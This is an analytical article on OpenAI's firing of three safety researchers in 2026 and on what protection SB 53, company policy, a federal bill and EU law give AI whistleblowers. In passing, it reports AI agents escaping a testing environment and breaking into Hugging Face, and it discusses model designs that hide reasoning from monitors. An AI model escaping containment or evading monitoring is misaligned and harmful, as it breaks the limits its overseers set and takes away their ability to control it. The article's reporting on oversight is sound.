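OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that day that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The researchers deny this and call OpenAI's stated reasons a pretext. SB 53 and OpenAI's longer Raising Concerns Policy were nine months old at the time. No court appears to have considered whether either protects people in this position.

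### How a leak inquiry led to the dismissals

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI gave METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, six days to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

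Balesni was also in contact with Greenblatt about the design of future models. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step in a "chain of thought", which researchers read to catch misbehaviour. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a longer Journal report, reports that Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with him.

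On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and the three say they weren't its source either.

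### The reasons OpenAI gave

Each researcher reports being given a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property.

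Wang, whose account involves neither METR nor Signal, said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and had asked the company to remove it almost a year before. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately and told nobody what was in it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, OpenAI must have objected to something else Wang did, but it hasn't publicly said what.

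On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their statement that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time". They worried that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

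OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the letter on monitoring and outside assessors but did not set out the rules the researchers had asked for. The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

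Several facts support OpenAI's account. A news story about the design of its newest model gave it an ordinary reason to look for a leak. It had also tolerated blunt criticism from these employees. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written there that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI may also have had evidence that it couldn't publish without exposing secrets or breaching someone's privacy.

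But privacy doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the researchers themselves, since it could have given each of them a written explanation in confidence. All three say they never received one stating which information they had mishandled. Zvi suggests that the company may have learned from the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, when it specified what he had done wrong and looked worse as a result. That would give OpenAI a reason to say little whether or not its case was strong, so its silence is poor evidence that its stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext.

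OpenAI may also have made an honest mistake. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If OpenAI's security team sincerely but wrongly concluded that the three had leaked secrets, the firings were unfair but not necessarily retaliation.

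It remains unproven what information the three shared, whether it was confidential, and whether their safety work influenced OpenAI's decision. Press reports differ on what the information was about. The Journal wrote that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models, while Bloomberg, according to Nolan, reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

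### Would SB 53 or OpenAI's policy protect them?

The researchers probably qualify as covered employees under SB 53. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the law's definition of critical safety incidents includes some cases in which a model uses deception to evade monitoring. Wang also worked on safety, but less is publicly known about her duties.

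Their concerns about hidden reasoning clearly qualify as safety concerns under the broad definition in OpenAI's policy. SB 53 is narrower, and a proposal that the whole industry avoid a type of design may be too general to count as a report of a "specific and substantial danger". A warning that a particular OpenAI model could already escape the company's control because nobody could read its reasoning would be much more likely to count.

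Korbak also complained inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access for its investigation. The policy would probably cover this complaint too, since a poor investigation could leave a danger in place. He would have more difficulty claiming protection under SB 53, unless limiting METR's access broke a commitment in the safety framework that OpenAI publishes under the law.

The researchers raised at least some of these concerns with people who can receive protected reports under SB 53. The law doesn't require employees to use a hotline or say that they are making a whistleblower report, so Balesni's conversation with a senior executive probably counts if what he said was specific enough. None of the three appears to have said publicly that they used OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line. A report there would have left a dated record, which could now help them in court.

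METR is not a protected recipient under SB 53, which lists public authorities and certain people within the company. METR's staff were investigating OpenAI's conduct, but as outsiders they don't count as covered employees with authority to investigate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote, in comments that Nolan quotes, that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. OpenAI's policy also allows reports to outside authorities, but being invited to investigate one incident doesn't make METR an authority.

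Korbak's case therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI had authorised him to share. If he sent Greenblatt part of a log that METR needed for its investigation, he was doing his job, and OpenAI could object only to his use of Signal, which it had not approved. If he instead explained a secret feature of Astra's design that OpenAI had excluded from the investigation, neither SB 53 nor the policy would protect that message, even if the feature was dangerous. But he could have sent the same explanation to California's Attorney General if he had reasonable cause to believe that the feature created a catastrophic danger. Nobody has shown publicly that he sent Greenblatt either kind of message.

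Clear rules in advance would have made the case easier to judge. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access", it told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. An Anthropic employee who described a secret architecture to METR would also be breaking the rules, but she would know that beforehand.

If the three sued under SB 53, they would first have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. They could point to their months of internal criticism, the lack of written reasons for the firings, and OpenAI's confusing answer about Wang's email access. OpenAI would reply that the leak inquiry came directly before the firings and that other employees criticise the company without losing their jobs. If the three showed that a report had contributed, OpenAI would have to prove, to the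 law's higher standard, that it would have fired them even without the report.

The loss of the disappearing messages could hurt either side in such a case. The messages might have shown that Korbak and Balesni shared only what OpenAI allowed, or they might have contained the proof of a leak that OpenAI would need to meet its higher standard. Korbak called the disappearing-message setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said using Signal wasn't the only reason for the firings, so it would presumably rely on other evidence too.

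### What lawmakers, regulators and OpenAI did next

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer. Neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the researchers appears to have become public.

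California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The suit alleges violations of the state's unfair competition law and cites at least 80 cyber incidents, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Press accounts of the case describe escaped agents and inadequate safeguards, not the dismissals. The suit could still matter to OpenAI's staff, because SB 53 protects a covered employee who knows that the company misled the public about a catastrophic risk and reports it to the Attorney General's office.

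On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. This is some evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge, which Zvi understood as a promise of the same access that employees have.

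The agreements also limit what the assessors can do with information from OpenAI's staff. Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor during training. If Apollo finds this in the logs, it can publish the finding, though confidential details may be redacted. If it finds no record and OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

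The restriction stops Apollo from publishing rumours as facts, but it also makes the assessment depend partly on whether employees will point Apollo to the right records. After the Journal's longer report, Wang worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating in writing which subjects employees may discuss with assessors and promising not to punish them for doing so. SB 53 doesn't protect a conversation with Apollo any more than one with METR.

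### Aschenbrenner, and the critics who resigned

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its superalignment team, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

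Aschenbrenner might have had a stronger claim than the three researchers if SB 53 had existed then. By his account, he had sent his security memo to OpenAI's directors, and the company had linked the memo to his dismissal. If that's accurate, he would have had good evidence that the memo was a contributing factor. He would still have had to show that a board member counted as a person with authority over him, and that the weak security created a catastrophic danger, not just a risk of losing commercial secrets. OpenAI could then have tried to prove that it would have fired him for the brainstorming document alone.

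Other researchers resigned and then criticised their employers openly. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that when Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said this days before OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement and then also criticised the company.

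Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. As the Journal describes it, the warning revealed no technical secrets, so an NDA would not ordinarily forbid it. By then, Anthropic had also committed not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage such warnings. After he resigned, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of slowing the development of the most advanced AI.

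Coxon's example suggests that resigning can attract more attention than arguing inside a company, though the attack had already alarmed people when he gave his warning. A researcher who resigns gives up her job and her access to new evidence, and her NDA still binds her. Balesni, Korbak and Wang had tried to change OpenAI while working there, which meant discussing confidential subjects and dealing with outsiders under rules they considered unclear.

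The end of routine non-disparagement clauses probably helped the three researchers after they were dismissed. They publicly disputed OpenAI's account within about a week, whereas staff leaving in early 2024 faced exit papers that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that ban. But being free to criticise OpenAI did not get the three their jobs back or let them see the evidence it says it has against them.

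### Do internal reports work, and how risky are they?

A warning can reach the right people without solving the problem. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar cites The New York Times for this in his letter, and complains that OpenAI left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from him. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but the employees had identified an important weakness.

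Single cases can't show how often internal reporting fails or leads to retaliation. Advocates for whistleblowers often cite figures of more than 90% or 95%, which are easy to mistake for the chance that an internal reporter will suffer retaliation.

The first figure comes from a paper summarised in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues. The paper covers reported decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts. In 102 cases, the record made clear how the employee had reported. Of these employees, 91% had reported only inside the company, 5% only to the government, and 4% to both.

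The 95% figure probably comes from the same paper. In 19 of the cases, the employee was ruled to have suffered illegal retaliation, and 18 of those 19 employees (95%) had reported only internally. However, AIWI attributes its figure to cases documented by the SEC, while Kohn and colleagues took their cases from published legal decisions. With so few cases, the figure would have fallen to 89% if one fewer employee had reported only internally.

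Measuring the risk of reporting internally would also require knowing how many people did so and suffered no retaliation. The 102 cases include about 93 employees who reported only internally and 5 who went only to the government. If 9,300 employees had reported internally over those years and 500 to the government, 1% of each group would appear in the cases, and the two routes would be equally risky. If only 100 had gone to the government, that route would look five times as risky as reporting internally. If 5,000 had, it would look a tenth as risky. The paper's 91% figure would be the same in all three scenarios.

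Schweller (2024), in *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases*, quotes Kohn as inferring a "disproportionate rate of retaliation" against internal whistleblowers. The case counts can't support that, partly because published decisions leave out people who settled, never sued, or had to take their dispute to private arbitration. He may still be right for other reasons. A company can't easily punish somebody for a report it doesn't know about, and the SEC accepts anonymous tips. When a report is internal, the company often learns who is unhappy.

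A second common statistic doesn't fill the gap. AIWI writes that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 reported internally first. The SEC's wording, as reproduced in National Law Review, is looser. It says that about 60% of that year's award recipients were current or former insiders, and that more than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew of them. Some of the insiders counted in that 75% may therefore never have reported internally. The figure also leaves out everyone who reported only inside the company, the group whose size matters most.

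A survey of employees comes closer to measuring the risk, because it also counts people who reported without trouble. *The SEC Whistleblower Program Year in Review*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2014, cites an Ethics Resource Center survey in which 21% of employees who had reported workplace misconduct said they experienced some form of retaliation. That is a serious risk, but far below 91%. The survey is old, covers workplaces in general and relies on employees' own judgement of what counted as retaliation. It also doesn't show whether reporting to the government would have been safer.

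The risk at AI companies could be higher, because secrecy gives an employer more grounds for dismissal, or lower, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. Outsiders have little data to settle this. They couldn't learn what happened to the people who reported from usage figures alone, like those Anthropic has shared informally. AIWI says, without giving a number, that many AI insiders don't learn that their company has a whistleblowing system until it is too late. If that is right, a low number of reports could mean that few employees knew where to send them.

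## Would federal or European law protect employees whom SB 53 leaves out?

SB 53's new protections exclude contractors, most of a developer's staff and anyone who goes to the press, and they may exclude former employees. A bill before Congress would protect all of these groups except people who go to the press. European law already protects some people in every group, but mainly if they work in Europe.

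### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked OpenAI for its exit agreements in 2024, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and a person's job doesn't have to involve safety. The product manager who reads the pathogen results in a launch document would have the same rights as the researcher who ran the tests.

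One of the two kinds of problem employees could report is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak security would probably count as a report of one, and he wouldn't have had to show that a theft could cause a catastrophe.

An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, this definition doesn't require the danger to threaten 50 people in a single incident. An employee could report, for example, that a chatbot's bad medical advice was killing people one at a time and that the company was doing little about it.

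*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), AIWI's analysis of the bill, objects to the bill's phrase "appropriately respond". It argues that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic. This overstates the employee's burden, because the bill also protects reports of what she "reasonably believes" to be a violation. If her managers added a weak filter after reading the pathogen results, she would have to show that her doubts about the filter were reasonable, not that it failed. Still, if the phrase were deleted, she would not have to argue this point at all, and no comparable federal law requires her to.

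The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside safety organisations, so it wouldn't have protected the dismissed OpenAI researchers' messages to Ryan Greenblatt.

### What an employee could recover

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. As Gitau and colleagues read the bill, she would have up to six years to sue, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that is later, but never more than ten years.

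Those generous limits could mislead her, because they apply to the lawsuit, which she can bring only after complaining to the department. Under the bill, the complaint follows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days. An employee dismissed in March who waited until autumn to complain might lose her case.

If she won, her employer would have to reinstate her, pay twice her lost wages with interest, and compensate her for other losses and legal costs. SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for lost wages.

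An employee's award could depend on whether the court counted equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay were out of work for two years before winning her case, twice her lost salary would be about $1.1 million. Including the equity she would have received would raise that to about $2.2 million, before interest and any deduction for other earnings. The bill doesn't settle whether equity counts, and there is little case law on unvested equity.

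The bill gives employees more protection for equity they already own. It prohibits discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", so a company that excluded a former employee from a tender offer because she had written to a senator would probably violate it.

Proving the reason for a dismissal would remain difficult. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. AIWI wants courts to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. California already uses a similar presumption.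 Such a presumption would help employees who can't see the company's internal messages, though it could also briefly shield someone who made a report because she expected to be fired.

### Which contracts the bill would override

No contract could waive an employee's rights under the bill, and her employer couldn't force her into arbitration first. A company therefore couldn't use an NDA or a non-disparagement clause to punish a protected report, even if the clause was one of the mutual ones that OpenAI and Anthropic left in force. Non-disparagement clauses would still apply to other criticism, such as an essay calling the company reckless.

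Like the British law, the bill wouldn't penalise a company for writing a clause that appears to forbid protected reports, so the clause could still deter staff who believed it. Gitau and colleagues propose banning such clauses, using the SEC's Rule 21F-17 as a model. SB 53 already forbids developers from making or enforcing such clauses, but only for reports by covered employees.

### Grassley's attempt to pass it

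In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before the congressional recess, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unanimous consent gets a bill through the Senate quickly, but a single senator can block it (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. No published account appears to name an objector.

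Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track one of them, which would require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). His views on whistleblower protection can't be inferred from this objection.

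Twenty-two groups outside Congress wrote in support of Grassley's bill to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it (US Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). If the bill does not become law before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

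Democrats will control both chambers in January, which should help the bill because half of the senators who introduced it are Democrats. But according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress.

### Could Congress override SB 53?

Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law, so SB 53 would remain in force if the bill passed. Other federal proposals could remove SB 53's protections before Congress passes any of its own. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one.

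In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that would override some state AI laws, including SB 53. Politico obtained the draft, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI safety advocates criticised the draft, and Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company would revise the language on state laws.

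Public accounts of the draft don't mention SB 53's employee protections, and the draft's effect on them would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode all of SB 53, the protections would end along with the transparency rules. If it overrode only state rules on how companies develop and test models, the protections would probably survive, because a ban on dismissing whistleblowers regulates employment. Anthropic praised these protections in 2025, so it would have good reason to exempt them explicitly.

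The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July, raises the same uncertainty. It grew out of their earlier draft, which would override state laws on building AI models for three years but keep general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A company could argue that SB 53's employee protections aren't general law because they apply only to frontier developers.

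Trahan has since begun to rework the bill so that it would override only less stringent state laws, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SB 53's protections for employees would presumably survive that version if the federal protections were weaker.

SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer broke its transparency rules. If Congress replaced those rules but left the employee protections in place, the protections could still weaken, because there would be no breach of the state rules to report. California's Section 1102.5 would fill much of this gap, because it also covers reports of breaches of federal law.

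### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and appears to contain no whistleblower protections. Employees there rely instead on Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry. It protects current and former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless an exception applies, such as imminent and serious danger.

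Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, protects good-faith disclosures of violations. METR reads it as possibly covering disclosures to the press, but a court could decide that legislators meant only reports to the authorities, so an employee who relied on it when going to a newspaper would be taking a risk.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law they learn about through work. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive covers employees in any role, former employees, contractors, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

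The directive protects reports of a danger only if it involves a breach of the law. In practice, this covers many dangers because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to public safety. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

Suppose the pathogen researcher works in Dublin, and her company sells the model in Europe with safeguards she thinks are too weak. She could report this as a failure to reduce a systemic risk if she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true. If the company used the model only for its own research, the AI Act might not apply, and she might have no breach to report.

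The directive also protects some people who go public. Suppose she writes to the responsible authority on 1 March 2027. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases, to tell her what it has done or plans to do. If it takes no appropriate action in that time, she may give her evidence to a newspaper. Complaining only to her employer wouldn't normally be enough.

She may go straight to the newspaper if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if she has good reason to think that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach.

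These rules come close to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, which would protect public disclosure after other processes had failed. But under the directive, a court can review the employee's judgement that those processes failed. If she meets the conditions, her NDA can't make her liable for revealing what she reasonably thought necessary to expose the breach, and she can't waive that protection. Once she shows that she made the report and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

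The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions and updates through an encrypted system. For the tool's first eight months, the directive didn't yet apply to reports of AI Act breaches unless the conduct also broke other EU rules that the directive covered.

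A researcher in San Francisco could also use the tool, but European law probably wouldn't stop her American employer from dismissing her under a Californian contract. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities as recipients, so she would be safer sending the same facts to California's Attorney General. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the directive and depend on British law.

### What the EU's Code of Practice expects

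In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks companies that make the most capable models to promote a healthy risk culture. Examples of how to do this include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year, making the policy easy to find (for instance, by publishing it), and not retaliating against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

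Because these are only examples, a company can sign the code and keep its policy private. Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. None of the three signatories had published a full whistleblower policy by June 2026.

### Who would gain protection

Staff of outside evaluators have some of the best evidence about dangerous models. Grassley's bill would bar an evaluator's employer from punishing her for writing to a regulator, but Gitau and colleagues note that it wouldn't protect her from the developer whose model she tests. The developer could still end her organisation's access, which might frighten her employer as much as a lawsuit.

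| Whom SB 53 leaves out | Protection in force | Protection proposed or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| Staff without safety duties | California's Section 1102.5 for breaches of law; New York's Section 740; the EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, including for dangers that break no law |
| Individual contractors | New York's Section 740; the EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
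| Former employees, whom SB 53 may not cover | New York's Section 740; the EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Staff of outside evaluators | The EU directive, if their organisation is a contractor or supplier | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but only against their own employer |
| People who go to the press | The EU directive and British law, both under conditions | Possibly Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 |
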